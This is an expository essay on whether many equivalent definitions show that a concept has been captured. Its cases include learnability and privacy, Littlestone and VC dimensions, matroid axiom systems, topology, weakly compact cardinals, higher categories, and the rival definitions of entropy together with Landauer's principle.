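In *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension*, Alon, Livni and colleagues (2018) proved that no algorithm can learn thresholds on an infinite line with approximate privacy. For n possible positions, a private algorithm needs at least a constant multiple of log* n examples, where log* n is the number of times we must take logarithms to base 2 to bring n down to 1 or less. This number grows without limit but extremely slowly, and is only 5 when n is 2^65536, which has 19,729 digits. They extended the result using Saharon Shelah's theorem from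 logic that a class of infinite Littlestone dimension contains arbitrarily long threshold sequences, meaning points and concepts that behave like thresholds on a line. So if a class is not online learnable, no algorithm can learn it privately.

Bun, Livni and Moran (2020) proved the converse in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction*. From a learner that makes few mistakes online, they constructed one that has some fixed probability of returning exactly the same rule when given a fresh sample, a property they called global stability. To learn privately, we can run this learner on many separate batches of data and publish a rule that it returns often. Each person's data affects only one batch, so it barely changes how often each rule comes up, and adding random noise to the counts hides that change.

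Together the two results show that a class is online learnable if and only if it is approximately privately learnable. This was surprising because an online learner faces an opponent and has no privacy requirement, whereas a private learner gets an ordinary random sample. Bun and colleagues explain that both kinds of learning involve stability. They also warn that the equivalence is mainly of theoretical interest, because the number of examples a private learner needs can be very different from the number of mistakes an online learner makes. The equivalence also fails for pure privacy. Alon and colleagues report that Vitaly Feldman and David Xiao found classes of Littlestone dimension 2 that approximately private algorithms can learn but purely private ones can't. However, approximate privacy was already a standard definition, so nobody had adjusted it to produce the equivalence.

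Every online learnable class is PAC learnable, because a class that isn't PAC learnable shatters arbitrarily large sets, and an opponent can ask about the shattered points one after another and reject every answer. But some PAC learnable classes, such as thresholds on the real line, are not online learnable. Learnability therefore has two groups of equivalent definitions. By Porter's uniqueness condition, this would stop either group's agreement from counting as evidence of capture, but only if we treat the groups as rival definitions of a single concept. A person choosing between them can ask whether the data will come from a fixed distribution or from an opponent.

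### The same dimensions in logic

Shelah's theorem came from his work on classifying mathematical theories by how complicated their models can be. A formula such as x < y defines a class of sets, because each value of y picks out the set of x values that satisfy it. Logicians call a formula NIP, for lacking the "independence property", if there is a limit to the size of the sets this class shatters. They call it stable if there is a limit to the length of the class's threshold sequences. On the real numbers, x < y is NIP but not stable.

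*A Guide to NIP theories* (2012) credits Michael Laskowski with pointing out in 1992 that a formula is NIP exactly when it has finite VC dimension. Chase and Freitag found the matching result for online learning in *Model Theory and Machine Learning* (2018). Littlestone dimension is the same quantity as a rank that Shelah had defined, and it is finite exactly when the formula is stable. They were surprised that nobody had pointed this out, and suggested that researchers in online learning had concentrated more on algorithms than on measures of complexity.

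The connection is useful because logicians had already spent more than forty years proving that particular theories are stable, and each proof provides examples of online learnable classes. For instance, sets defined by polynomial equations of limited degree have finite Littlestone dimension, whereas sets defined by inequalities may not. The link to VC dimension is also useful. *Fast approximation and learning of binary classification tasks in o-minimal structures* (2026) reports that logical methods establish PAC learnability for most neural network designs in practical use.

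The bound on the number of labellings, now usually called the Sauer–Shelah lemma, was also discovered separately in different fields. Vapnik and Chervonenkis published a version in probability in 1971, and in 1972 Norbert Sauer published it in combinatorics and Shelah in logic. Shelah's results also imply that the Littlestone dimension remains finite when points and concepts change places, but the best general bound on how much it could grow was doubly exponential. Hatami and Lalov (2026), in *Littlestone Dimension and Its Dual*, reduced this to a single exponential, which is the best possible apart from the constant in the exponent.

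Few cases of convergence have such independent starting points. But Shelah was not trying to define learning, so his arrival at the same dimensions can't show that learning theorists captured it. It is better evidence that these dimensions mark natural distinctions in mathematics. The many equivalent definitions of weakly compact cardinals are evidence of the same kind.

### More than two labels

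The equivalences above are for concepts with only two labels, yes and no. With infinitely many labels, PAC learning no longer requires uniform convergence. Amit Daniely and colleagues studied examples of this kind. A simple one has a concept for each set A of numbers between 0 and 1, which labels every point in A with the set's name, "A", and every other point "none". A learner that sees the label "A" even once knows the correct concept. If it sees only "none", it can predict "none" everywhere, since A is probably small. The class is therefore easy to learn, but uniform convergence fails. To see why, suppose that A is empty and every number is equally likely. For any sample, the concept for the set of all numbers outside it fits the sample perfectly but is wrong on every other number.

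There are several ways to extend VC dimension to more than two labels, and they no longer agree. The DS dimension, named after Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, is the one that characterizes PAC learning. Nataly Brukhim and colleagues proved in 2022 that a class is PAC learnable exactly when its DS dimension is finite. A class DS-shatters n points if its labellings of those points include a finite, non-empty collection in which, for every labelling and every point, another labelling in the collection differs only at that point. With two labels, this means that flipping any label gives another labelling in the collection, so the collection must contain all 2ⁿ labellings, which is ordinary shattering. With more labels, a much smaller fraction of the possible labellings can be enough.

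With infinitely many labels, a learnable class may have no sample compression scheme of fixed size. Cai and colleagues describe a result of Chirag Pabbaraju, who constructed such a class with DS dimension 1. The size of any compression scheme for it must grow almost as fast as the logarithm of the number of examples. For finitely many labels, *Optimal Unambiguous DNFs and Alon-Saks-Seymour* (2026) constructs classes with c labels whose schemes must have size at least proportional to √(log c), although Balas Natarajan's older extension of VC dimension is 1 for all of them.

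The online group also has fewer known equivalences when concepts can leave some points unlabelled. *Ramsey Theorems for Trees and a General 'Private Learning Implies Online Learning'* (2024) proves that private learnability still requires finite Littlestone dimension, but leaves open whether finite Littlestone dimension is enough for private learnability. It also shows that such a class can have no long threshold sequences and still not be privately learnable, which can't happen when every point has a label.

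### Learners that no program can match

All the definitions in the PAC group let a learner be any mathematical function, whether or not a program can compute it. In 2020, Sushant Agarwal, Shai Ben-David and colleagues began to study learners that have to be programs. The coin-tossing argument gives a PAC learnable class that no program can learn. For every program and every sample size m, we set aside a separate block of 2m points. Some labelling of the block gives that program an expected error of at least 1/4 after m examples. We then add to the class one concept that uses this labelling on the block and gives 0 everywhere else.

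No program can learn this class, because each one fails on some concept at every sample size. Yet the class has VC dimension at most 1, because only one concept has any 1s in a given block and so the class can't shatter two points. A learner that didn't have to be a program could predict 0 everywhere until it sees a 1, then return the one concept that fits. No program can do this, because none can compute all the labellings.

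Valentino Delle Rose and colleagues showed in 2023 that even finite Littlestone dimension doesn't guarantee that a program can learn the class. The definitions agree again if we strengthen the VC condition to require a program that, for some fixed k, takes any k + 1 points and finds a labelling of them that no concept in the class produces.

If any function counts as a learner, learnability can depend on unsettled questions about infinity. In *Learnability can be undecidable* (2019), Ben-David, Pavel Hrubeš and colleagues considered an unknown distribution that puts all its probability on finitely many numbers between 0 and 1. From a sample, the learner has to name a finite set that contains most of the probability. With whole numbers, it could name every number up to the largest in the sample. This fails between 0 and 1 because infinitely many numbers lie below the largest.

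If the continuum hypothesis is true, the learner can avoid this problem. We can then reorder the real numbers so that each has only countably many before it, and fix a list of those earlier numbers for each one. Given a sample, the learner finds the number x that comes last in the new order, and the other sample number y that is furthest along x's list. It names x and everything on x's list up to and including y. This finite set contains the whole sample but depends on only two of the sample's numbers, so Littlestone and Warmuth's argument shows that it probably contains most of the probability.

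Ben-David and colleagues proved that a learner exists exactly when there are only finitely many infinite sizes below that of the real numbers, a condition that the usual axioms of set theory can neither prove nor disprove. So no dimension that depends only on finite sets of points, as VC dimension does, can characterize this kind of learning.

Nobody could build the learner in this example, so the result has little bearing on practical machine learning. But it shows that the definitions in the PAC group all assume a learner need not be computable. If "learnable" means learnable by a person or a computer, these definitions are all too broad, and their agreement could not have revealed this. Kreisel asked about this kind of systematic error, and learning theorists found it by asking what a learner can compute.

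### Learning in the ordinary sense

For thresholds, the PAC definition fits the ordinary use of "learned" better. We would say that someone who sorts melons correctly except for a few borderline cases has learned to sort melons, even if an opponent could keep finding cases closer to the border.

In other cases the PAC definition fits less well. Every finite class is PAC learnable, including the class of all ways to label a thousand photographs. A learner can master that class only by memorizing the answers, since the labels of 999 photographs provide no information about the last. Conversely, convex polygons are not PAC learnable, because no single number of examples is enough for all of them. Yet for any limit on the number of corners, some number of examples is enough, so a learner that keeps receiving examples could eventually approximate any particular polygon well. We would ordinarily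 say that such a learner can learn polygons.

The requirement that new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones also excludes some everyday learning. We expect a child who has learned to add at school to add in a shop. And people learn to swim, or learn why the tides turn, without learning to label anything. The equivalence theorems don't settle whether these are learning too, because they assume that learning means predicting labels.

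## Matroids and other structures with many equivalent axiom systems

Turing and Martin-Löf each started from an informal idea and looked for a definition to match it. But some structures have many equivalent definitions even though nobody had thought about them before they were defined, so there is no earlier concept for the definitions to capture. Mathematicians still value the agreement, usually as a sign that the structure is natural.

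Matroids are a standard example. Vectors are linearly independent if none of them is a combination of the others. Hassler Whitney noticed that the edges of a network follow similar rules if we call a set of edges independent when it contains no closed loop. Oxley (2014), in *What is a Matroid?*, gives the axioms that Whitney published in 1935. A matroid is a finite set, some of whose subsets count as independent, such that:

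1. There is at least one independent set.
2. Every subset of an independent set is independent.
3. If X and Y are independent and X has one more element than Y, then we can add some element of X to Y and get a larger independent set.

Takeo Nakasawa published axioms for the same structures in the same year, and the subtitle of *A Lost Mathematician, Takeo Nakasawa* calls him "the forgotten father of matroid theory". Bartel van der Waerden reached similar axioms in his 1937 algebra textbook, where he compared linear dependence with how numbers can depend on one another through polynomial equations. The three men worked separately, but they all generalized from linear dependence, so the match between their axioms is not very surprising.

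### One matroid described in five ways

The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) form a matroid in which any two elements are independent but all three together are not, since the third vector is the sum of the other two. The three sides of a triangle form the same matroid, because it takes all three to make a loop. We can describe this matroid by listing its independent sets, but four other descriptions determine it equally well.

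| Description | In the example | A set is independent if |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sets | ∅, {a}, {b}, {c}, {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} | it is on the list |
| Bases: the largest independent sets | {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} | some basis contains it |
| Circuits: the smallest dependent sets | {a, b, c} | it contains no circuit |
| Rank: the size of a set's largest independent subset | the size of the set, up to a maximum of 2 | its rank equals its size |
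| Closure: a set plus every element that doesn't raise its rank | {a, b, c} for sets of two or three elements; smaller sets are their own closures | none of its elements is in the closure of the others |

The axioms for bases require that there is at least one basis, and that if x is in basis B₁ but not in basis B₂, replacing x in B₁ with some element of B₂ that is not in B₁ gives another basis. The axioms for circuits require that no circuit is empty, that none contains another, and that if two different circuits share an element, their union without that element contains a circuit. Neither list looks much like Whitney's, but a structure that satisfies any one of these lists can be translated into one that satisfies any other, and translating back returns the original.

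Garrett Birkhoff coined the word "cryptomorphism" for the relation between equivalent axiom systems, though he never formally defined it. Gian-Carlo Rota popularized the word through his work on matroids, which have dozens of equivalent axiom systems. The entry *matroid* in the online reference work nLab starts from closure and derives independent sets and bases from it.

Cryptomorphic descriptions carry the same information, but the work needed to extract it can differ greatly. Suppose a matroid has 40 elements, and its independent sets are those with at most 20 elements. If we make a single 20-element set dependent, the result is still a matroid. Someone who can only test whether particular sets are independent may have to try all 138 billion 20-element sets to detect the change. A single query for the size of the smallest circuit would reveal it, because that size falls from 21 to 20.

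### Open sets, closures and neighbourhoods

Topology is the study of properties, such as continuity, that don't depend on exact distances. Under its usual axioms, the empty set, the whole space, any union of open sets, and the intersection of any two open sets are all open.

Kazimierz Kuratowski started instead from closure, which adds to a set the points on its edge. The closure of the set of numbers strictly between 0 and 1 also includes 0 and 1. His axioms are that the closure of a set contains the set, that closing twice adds nothing, that the empty set is its own closure, and that the closure of A ∪ B is the union of the closures of A and B. A set is then open if its complement is its own closure. We can also start by specifying the neighbourhoods of each point, and call a set open if it is a neighbourhood of every point in it.

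These systems agree partly because mathematicians adjusted them. When Felix Hausdorff gave axioms for neighbourhoods in 1914, he required any two points to have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. Kuratowski's axioms allow spaces where this fails. The modern neighbourhood axioms match the others only because they leave out Hausdorff's requirement.

Matroid closure and topological closure share several rules, but they are different notions. In the matroid above, {a} and {b} are each their own closure, but the closure of {a, b} also contains c, which breaks Kuratowski's last rule.

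### Weakly compact cardinals and the rule of diversity

The definitions of a weakly compact cardinal come from different parts of mathematics, whereas the axiom systems for topology describe one idea in related terms. One of these definitions starts from a theorem of Frank Ramsey, which implies that if infinitely many people are at a party, then infinitely many of them all know one another or infinitely many are all strangers. This can fail for larger infinities. For example, we can divide the pairs of real numbers into two groups so that no uncountable set has all its pairs in one group. An uncountable cardinal κ is weakly compact if, however we divide the pairs from a set of size κ into two groups, some subset of size κ has all its pairs in one group.

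Maddy (1988), in *Believing the Axioms. I*, lists some equivalent definitions of a weakly compact cardinal κ. One uses a language whose sentences can be infinitely long but must be shorter than κ. Roughly, given κ sentences in this language, if any smaller number of them can be true together, then they can all be true together. Another definition is that κ is too large to reach from below by the usual operations of set theory, and every tree with κ levels, each smaller than κ, has a branch that goes all the way up. A third is that any statement of a certain kind that is true of the sets below κ is also true of those below some smaller cardinal, so no such statement can single out κ.

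Kanamori and Magidor cited this variety as evidence of naturalness. Maddy called the principle behind their argument "diversity" and included it among the rules of thumb that set theorists use to defend new axioms.

Kanamori and Magidor thought that the list of equivalences for zero-sharp went "much deeper". Zero-sharp is a set of whole numbers that encodes how Gödel's constructible universe falls short of the full universe of sets. It exists if and only if one player has a winning strategy in every infinite game of a certain kind. It also exists if and only if the constructible universe can be mapped into itself in a way that moves some sets but preserves all truths. The definitions of weak compactness extend Ramsey's theorem, the claim about branches and the claim about sets of sentences, which are all true of the smallest infinity, so it was reasonable to expect the definitions to be closely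 related. One reason the zero-sharp list seems deeper may be that games and mappings of the constructible universe had no such connection.

Diverse equivalent definitions are evidence that a concept is natural, but they can't show that anything falls under it. The usual axioms of set theory don't prove that uncountable weakly compact cardinals exist. If there are none, the definitions still agree, because no uncountable cardinal satisfies any of them. Adopting an axiom that such cardinals exist therefore requires other reasons. For larger cardinals, Maddy cites the theorems that their existence implies and the failure of attempts to derive a contradiction from it.

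### Rival models of higher categories

A category consists of objects and arrows between them, with a rule for joining one arrow to the next. A higher category also has arrows between arrows, arrows between those, and so on. For example, the objects can be the points of a surface, the arrows can be paths, and the arrows between arrows can be ways of deforming one path into another.

Paths show why it is hard to define a higher category exactly. Suppose we join two paths by spending half a minute on the first and half a minute on the second. If we join p to q and then add r, we spend 15 seconds on p, 15 on q and 30 on r. If we join q to r first and then put p in front, we spend 30 seconds on p and 15 on each of the others. The two results are different paths, although we can deform one smoothly into the other. So in a higher category, the rule that grouping doesn't matter holds only up to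 a deformation. The deformations must also fit together, up to further deformations, and a definition has to account for all of them.

According to *Dualizability in Low-Dimensional Higher Category Theory* (2013), John Baez and Peter May wrote in a proposal for a 2004 research programme that there were already many good definitions of higher categories, and that perhaps only a partial set of axioms was possible. One outside test of a definition is that higher categories whose arrows are all reversible should match the spaces that topologists already knew. Higher categories in which associativity holds exactly fail this test once they have three levels of arrows.

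The comparisons were most successful for higher categories in which all arrows above the first level are reversible. In one model, simplicial categories, any two consecutive arrows have one definite composite. In another, quasicategories, they may have several, and the model only specifies which arrows count as composites of which. In the mid-2000s Julia Bergner proved that simplicial categories are equivalent to two other models, and others soon added quasicategories. Some pairs of models were now connected by several chains of equivalences, and it wasn't clear that different chains gave the same translation. Bertrand Toën settled this by showing that the theory has only one nontrivial symmetry, which reverses every arrow. None of the known translations reverses arrows, so all chains between the same two models give the same translation.

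*On the Unicity of the Theory of Higher Categories* (Barwick and Schommer-Pries, 2011) gives five axioms for a theory of higher categories with n levels of arrows that need not be reversible. Among other things, the axioms require that we can build every higher category by gluing together simple cells (an object, an arrow, an arrow between arrows and so on), that a finite list of gluings gives the expected results, and that the theory is, in a weak sense, the smallest with these properties. Barwick and Schommer-Pries proved that only one theory satisfies the axioms, up to equivalence. The equivalence is unique apart from the choice of whether to reverse the arrows at each level, so with three levels there are eight equivalences. They also checked that the best-known models satisfy the axioms.

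Their theorem also covers models not yet proposed, since any model that satisfies the axioms must agree with the rest. But the axioms are not independent of the models. Barwick and Schommer-Pries state them in the language of quasicategories, one of the models they are comparing. The 2013 notes derive their four-axiom version from properties the theory was already expected to have. This doesn't affect the proof, but it means the axioms can't count as another definition that agreed independently. Dominic Verity's complicial sets were a better test, because he had proposed them before the axioms appeared, and in 2013 it was still an open problem whether a version of them satisfied the axioms.

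### Cheap and informative equivalences

We can make the number of equivalent definitions as large as we like. For example, we can list the dependent sets of a matroid instead of the independent ones and rewrite the axioms to match. A more serious problem is that an arbitrary concept can inherit the equivalences of a natural one. Call a matroid lucky if its number of bases is a multiple of 17. We can describe lucky matroids by their independent sets, bases, circuits, rank or closure, because all the translations still work. They therefore have as many equivalent axiom systems as matroids do, but nobody would call them a natural kind of structure.

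An equivalence is more informative if the two definitions have separate origins. One such equivalence for matroids comes from the problem of making the best choice under constraints. Suppose each element has a weight and we want the heaviest independent set. The greedy method keeps adding the heaviest remaining element that leaves the set independent. If the only independent sets are ∅, {a}, {b}, {c} and {b, c}, and the weights of a, b and c are 3, 2 and 2, the greedy method takes a and stops with a total of 3, while {b, c} weighs 4. Whitney's third axiom fails here, because we can't add b or c to {a}. Oxley proves that, among structures that satisfy the first two axioms, matroids are exactly those for which the greedy method works whatever the weights are. Whitney wasn't thinking about weights, and no one trying to restate his axioms would look for the greedy method. Lucky matroids have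 no such characterization, because the method also works on matroids that aren't lucky.

A hard proof is another good sign, because if an equivalence took years to prove, it is unlikely that somebody wrote the second definition to match the first. A hard proof isn't essential, though, since the proof about the greedy method is short and we still know from the subject matter that the two ideas had separate origins. A tedious proof that two codings are equivalent may also reveal very little.

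The most useful equivalences carry theorems from one setting to another. The complements of a matroid's bases are the bases of another matroid, called its dual. In the triangle, these complements are {a}, {b} and {c}, so any two sides form a circuit in the dual. Removing any two sides also cuts off a corner of the triangle. Oxley explains that for every network, the circuits of the dual are the minimal sets of edges whose removal breaks the network into more pieces. Any theorem about the circuits of all matroids is therefore also a theorem about these cuts. Similarly, André Joyal and Jacob Lurie developed an extensive theory of quasicategories, and people who prefer another model can use its results.

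### Natural without being correct

Matroids also show that a natural structure need not capture the idea that inspired it. Oxley asks how well Whitney's axioms describe linear independence, or more precisely, whether every matroid comes from a set of vectors. One matroid on seven elements comes from vectors only if their coordinates belong to a number system where 1 + 1 = 0, and another does so only where 1 + 1 is not 0. Their direct sum, a matroid on fourteen elements, therefore cannot come from any set of vectors.

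Whitney's axioms are too broad as a definition of linear independence, because they admit matroids that don't come from any set of vectors. The dozens of equivalent systems admit the same matroids, so their agreement could not have revealed the problem. Mathematicians don't regard these extra matroids as a mistake, since the greedy method and duality work for them too. But if the aim had been to capture an existing concept, the same examples would have refuted the axioms.

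Chen argues that convergence can justify studying something without showing that anyone has defined it correctly. His main example is Foreman's attempt to extend the agreement between two spaces of measure-preserving transformations. Foreman had to define a "model" of these transformations, and he chose conditions that ruled out easy counterexamples and kept the theorem interesting. Since he wasn't trying to match an ordinary meaning of "model", he couldn't get that meaning wrong.

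Chen's distinction also changes how we should judge definitions that people have adjusted to agree, such as the modern axioms for neighbourhoods. If we are asking whether the definitions capture a concept, each adjustment makes their agreement weaker evidence. A mathematician who only wants a good subject to study can adjust definitions freely, but then has to justify continuing by the theorems they lead to.

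## Entropy: one concept or several

Physicists and communication engineers both use the formula −Σ p log p and call it entropy. They may have found the same quantity in two places, or they may be using the same formula for different things. Binney (2026), in *Entropy*, dates a clear understanding of entropy to 1947. But Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics*, list the definition of entropy among the questions on which physicists still disagree, although all the relevant facts have long been in print.

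### What each entropy belongs to

Rudolf Clausius defined entropy in the nineteenth century for a body in equilibrium, whose temperature, pressure and volume are no longer changing. If the body reversibly absorbs a small amount of heat Q at absolute temperature T, its entropy rises by Q/T. This definition does not involve molecules or probability. Frigg and Werndl (2011) add in *Entropy*, a survey of the different notions, that it does not involve the popular idea of entropy as disorder either.

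Ludwig Boltzmann's entropy belongs to a macrostate, the state of a body as described by a few large-scale quantities such as pressure and temperature. A microstate specifies the position and velocity of every molecule. If W microstates are compatible with a macrostate, its entropy is

S = k ln W,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At every moment a gas is in some macrostate, so each individual gas has a Boltzmann entropy, even when it is not in equilibrium.

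J. Willard Gibbs's entropy is a property of a probability distribution over microstates. If microstate i has probability pᵢ, the entropy is −k Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, with an integral replacing the sum when the microstates form a continuum.

Claude Shannon defined the entropy of a source of messages as −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits, where pᵢ is the probability of message i. If a source sends A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D each an eighth of the time, its entropy is 1.75 bits. If we write A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111, we use an average of 1.75 digits per letter, and no code uses fewer. A single message has no Shannon entropy, whereas algorithmic complexity measures single strings.

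### A gas doubles its volume

Suppose a partition divides an insulated box in half, with a mole of ideal gas on the left and nothing on the right. When we remove the partition, the gas spreads through the whole box. It takes in no heat and does no work, so its temperature stays the same.

To find the change in Clausius's entropy, we need a reversible process between the same two states. We can let the gas push a piston out slowly while a heat bath keeps the gas at a constant temperature T. The gas absorbs heat equal to the work it does, which is RT ln 2, where R is the gas constant. Dividing by T gives R ln 2, or about 5.76 joules per kelvin.

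We can get the same number by counting microstates. Each of the N molecules now has twice as much room, so W grows by a factor of 2ᴺ and Boltzmann's entropy rises by Nk ln 2. For one mole, that equals R ln 2, because R is Avogadro's number times k.

If all W microstates have probability 1/W, Gibbs's formula reduces to k ln W, so the entropies of the equilibrium distributions before and after also differ by R ln 2. Shannon's formula gives an increase of N bits, because it takes one bit per molecule to specify which half of the box it is in. Multiplying by k ln 2 converts bits into joules per kelvin and gives 5.76 again.

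### The same expansion separates them

The calculation for Gibbs's entropy used two different equilibrium distributions, one for each volume. But when we remove the partition, the laws of motion don't turn the first distribution into the second. Different microstates never merge, and by Liouville's theorem a set of microstates keeps its total volume in phase space as it moves. The Gibbs entropy of the first distribution therefore never changes, while the thermodynamic entropy rises by 5.76 joules per kelvin.

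The distribution, evolved forward in time, covers only one in 2ᴺ of the microstates available in the full box. If we reversed every velocity in any of these microstates, the gas would return to the left half. No ordinary instrument can distinguish them from the others.

Gibbs suggested blurring the distribution, which physicists call coarse-graining. Suppose eight microstates are divided into two cells of four, and at first the system is equally likely to be in any of the four microstates in one cell. The entropy is k ln 4. Later the system is equally likely to be in any of four microstates, two in each cell, and the entropy is still k ln 4. But if we average the probabilities within each cell, all eight microstates get probability 1/8, and the entropy becomes k ln 8.

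E. T. Jaynes rejected this remedy in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* (1965). The blurred and unblurred distributions predict the same pressures and temperatures, so the difference between their entropies depends on how we chose the cells and not on the gas. Frigg and Werndl add that it is difficult to determine under what conditions the blurred entropy increases.

Goldstein and colleagues conclude that Boltzmann's entropy is the thermodynamic entropy. When we remove the partition, the gas's actual microstate moves into macrostates of larger and larger volume, and the equilibrium macrostate takes up more than 99.99 per cent of the total volume. They concede that there is no unique way to divide microstates into macrostates, but argue that the choice matters less as the number of molecules grows. An advantage of their account is that the entropy of this particular gas rises without anyone having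 to replace one distribution with another. However, Frigg and Werndl report that the arguments that typical microstates behave this way remain controversial.

### Jaynes's defence of Gibbs

Jaynes thought the constancy of Gibbs's entropy was exactly what one needs to prove the second law of thermodynamics. He starts with a body in equilibrium, where the Gibbs entropy of the equilibrium distribution equals the measured entropy. The body then changes without exchanging heat, and the Gibbs entropy stays constant while the distribution evolves. When the body returns to equilibrium, we measure its new energy. Of all distributions with that average energy, the equilibrium distribution has the greatest Gibbs entropy, and this maximum is the new measured entropy. It can't be less than the Gibbs entropy of the evolved distribution, which equals the original measured entropy, so the measured entropy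 can't have fallen.

In the expanding gas, the value carried forward is the old entropy, and the new measured value is higher by R ln 2. The proof allows this difference, but it requires us to calculate the final entropy without the carried-forward distribution, which discards what we know about the gas's past. Jaynes justified this on the grounds that experimenters control a few large-scale quantities, while the microstate varies at random from one repetition to the next. A process that works every time must therefore end in a macrostate with room for all the microstates it could have started from.

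Jaynes also pointed to Erwin Hahn's spin echoes, an experiment in which the past does matter. The magnetic nuclei in a sample show no overall magnetization, then suddenly develop a large one, because earlier treatment left them in a very unusual microstate. Jaynes concluded that the second law holds only for processes that start from complete equilibrium.

The best-known result in his paper is a comparison with another formula of Boltzmann's. Instead of counting microstates of the whole gas, this one takes the distribution w for a single molecule and multiplies its entropy by N:

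S = −Nk ∫ w ln w.

The one-molecule formula for entropy ignores any connection between molecules. Two coins that always land the same way have one bit of entropy together, but adding their separate entropies gives two. Jaynes proved that the one-molecule formula never gives a lower entropy than Gibbs's, and that the two agree only if the molecules are independent. At equilibrium, the one-molecule formula gives a fluid the entropy of an ideal gas with the same temperature and density.

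The error can be large enough to measure. Suppose the molecules are hard and take up room, so that the pressure is RT/(V − b) instead of RT/V, and b is a tenth of the initial volume. Doubling the volume at constant temperature then raises the thermodynamic entropy by R ln(1.9/0.9), or about 6.21 joules per kelvin, while the one-molecule formula gives 5.76.

Jaynes's result doesn't count against S = k ln W, which he accepted and considered equivalent to Gibbs's formula for large systems. Frigg and Werndl call Jaynes's comparison useless, because Boltzmann's entropy and the formula Jaynes named after Boltzmann need not agree once molecules interact. That seems too harsh, since Jaynes's warning about interacting molecules is correct. But the warning doesn't affect the version of Boltzmann's entropy that Goldstein and colleagues defend.

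*Inconsistent thermostatistics and negative absolute temperatures* (2013) also argues for "Gibbs" against "Boltzmann", but the names mean something different here. "Boltzmann" means counting the microstates with a given energy, and "Gibbs" means counting those with that energy or less. Ten atoms that can each hold one unit of energy or none have 252 microstates with five units in total and 210 with six. Adding the sixth unit therefore lowers the entropy by the first count, and the temperature is negative because temperature is the rate at which energy rises with entropy. The second count rises from 638 to 848, so the temperature stays positive. For an ordinary gas the two counts give nearly the same entropy, because almost all the microstates up to a given energy have energies close to that limit.

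### Is entropy about what we know?

In 1957 Jaynes made the most influential case for a single concept. He accepted that a shared formula "does not in itself establish any connection between these fields" (quoted in Chua, *Degeneration and Entropy*). To make the connection, he proposed that we always use the distribution with the greatest Shannon entropy among those that fit what we know, because any other choice would assume something we have no evidence for.

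Suppose we know only that a die's long-run average is 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5. The maximum entropy principle gives a six a probability of about 0.35 and a one about 0.05, with each number about 1.45 times as likely as the one before. If we instead know only a body's average energy, the same calculation gives the distribution physicists already used for a body in contact with a heat bath. On this view, statistical mechanics is a case of reasoning from limited information, and thermodynamic entropy measures how much information we lack.

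Chua objects that the calculation works equally well if the probabilities are objective chances, so its success is not evidence that entropy measures ignorance. He also quotes the philosopher David Albert, who asked whether our ignorance could help to make milk dissolve in coffee. If someone learned the exact microstate of the gas in our box, their probabilities would all be 0 or 1 and their Gibbs entropy would be as low as possible, but the gas would expand just as before.

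Jaynes held that a physical object has no entropy until we say which quantities we will measure and control. For a crystal of Rochelle salt, these might be temperature and pressure in one set of experiments, and temperature, strain and electric polarization in another. The entropy is a different function in each case. Grad (1961), in *The Many Faces of Entropy*, likewise assigned entropy to a chosen mathematical description of a system, not to the system alone. McGlynn (2025) has tried to revive Jaynes's treatment for teachers, and finds it surprising that people have largely forgotten it.

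I think this answer is right, but it weakens the case for entropy as ignorance. Once we have chosen the quantities, measurements of heat determine how the entropy changes, whatever anyone believes. Boltzmann's entropy depends on a similar choice of which microstates count as the same macrostate. So both sides can agree that entropy depends on the chosen description. They still disagree about whether its probabilities describe the world or a person's beliefs, and Shannon's formula is compatible with either view.

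### The price of erasing a bit

If information entropy and thermodynamic entropy are the same thing, erasing information should release heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that it does. A memory cell that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2. Resetting the cell to 0, whatever it held, reduces its entropy to zero, so by the second law the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2. The surroundings therefore receive at least kT ln 2 of heat, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. That is also the least work needed to compress a one-molecule gas to half its volume at that temperature.

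Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested the principle in 2012 with a tiny glass bead in water. They focused a laser on two nearby spots in rapid alternation, which made two traps with a barrier between them. The bead stood for 0 in one trap and 1 in the other. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier, pushed the bead towards one trap by moving the water, and raised the barrier, so that the bead ended up in the same trap wherever it had started. They calculated the heat from the bead's recorded path and the forces on it. Fast erasures released more heat than Landauer's minimum, and the average heat fell towards that minimum as the erasures became slower.

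The philosopher John Norton rejects the usual argument for Landauer's principle. A cell that holds a definite but unknown bit is like a molecule shut in one half of a box. Its thermodynamic entropy is the same whether or not we know which half, so the extra k ln 2 comes only from our uncertainty. A molecule that can move through the whole box does have the extra entropy, and Norton objects that the usual argument relies on treating the first case as if it were the second. He also argues that any molecular-scale process has to overcome random jostling to finish reliably, which dissipates much more energy than Landauer's minimum.

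The bead experiment doesn't settle this dispute. When Bérut and colleagues lowered the barrier, the bead could move between the traps, much as our gas could spread after we removed the partition. By ordinary thermodynamics, confining it again takes kT ln 2 of work, even if somebody knew the original bit. Their figure also leaves out the energy that ran the laser. Defenders can reply that a device with a second copy of the bit could use it to move the bead back without lowering the barrier, and so avoid that work. Information would then make a physical difference because it was recorded in another object, whether or not anybody knew it.

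*A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) argues that Shannon's entropy and John von Neumann's quantum version of it equal thermodynamic entropy for a body in equilibrium with a heat bath, but should not be identified with it in general. They also govern the energy requirements of some processes outside equilibrium. The guide favours "observational entropy", which combines our uncertainty about the macrostate with the Boltzmann entropy of each possible macrostate. Goldstein and colleagues object to a related proposal on the grounds that averaging over macrostates gives an average entropy rather than the entropy the system has.

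### Recent claims on both sides

*Thermodynamic Entropy as Information* (2025) claims that thermodynamic entropy is literally equivalent to information. It describes an algorithm that compresses a single simulated microstate of a material, recorded to finite precision, and reports that the number of bits remaining after compression, times k ln 2, gives the thermodynamic entropy. This could be a useful way to calculate entropies, but it is weaker as evidence that there is one concept, because Clausius's entropy is defined only in equilibrium, where nearly everyone already expected agreement.

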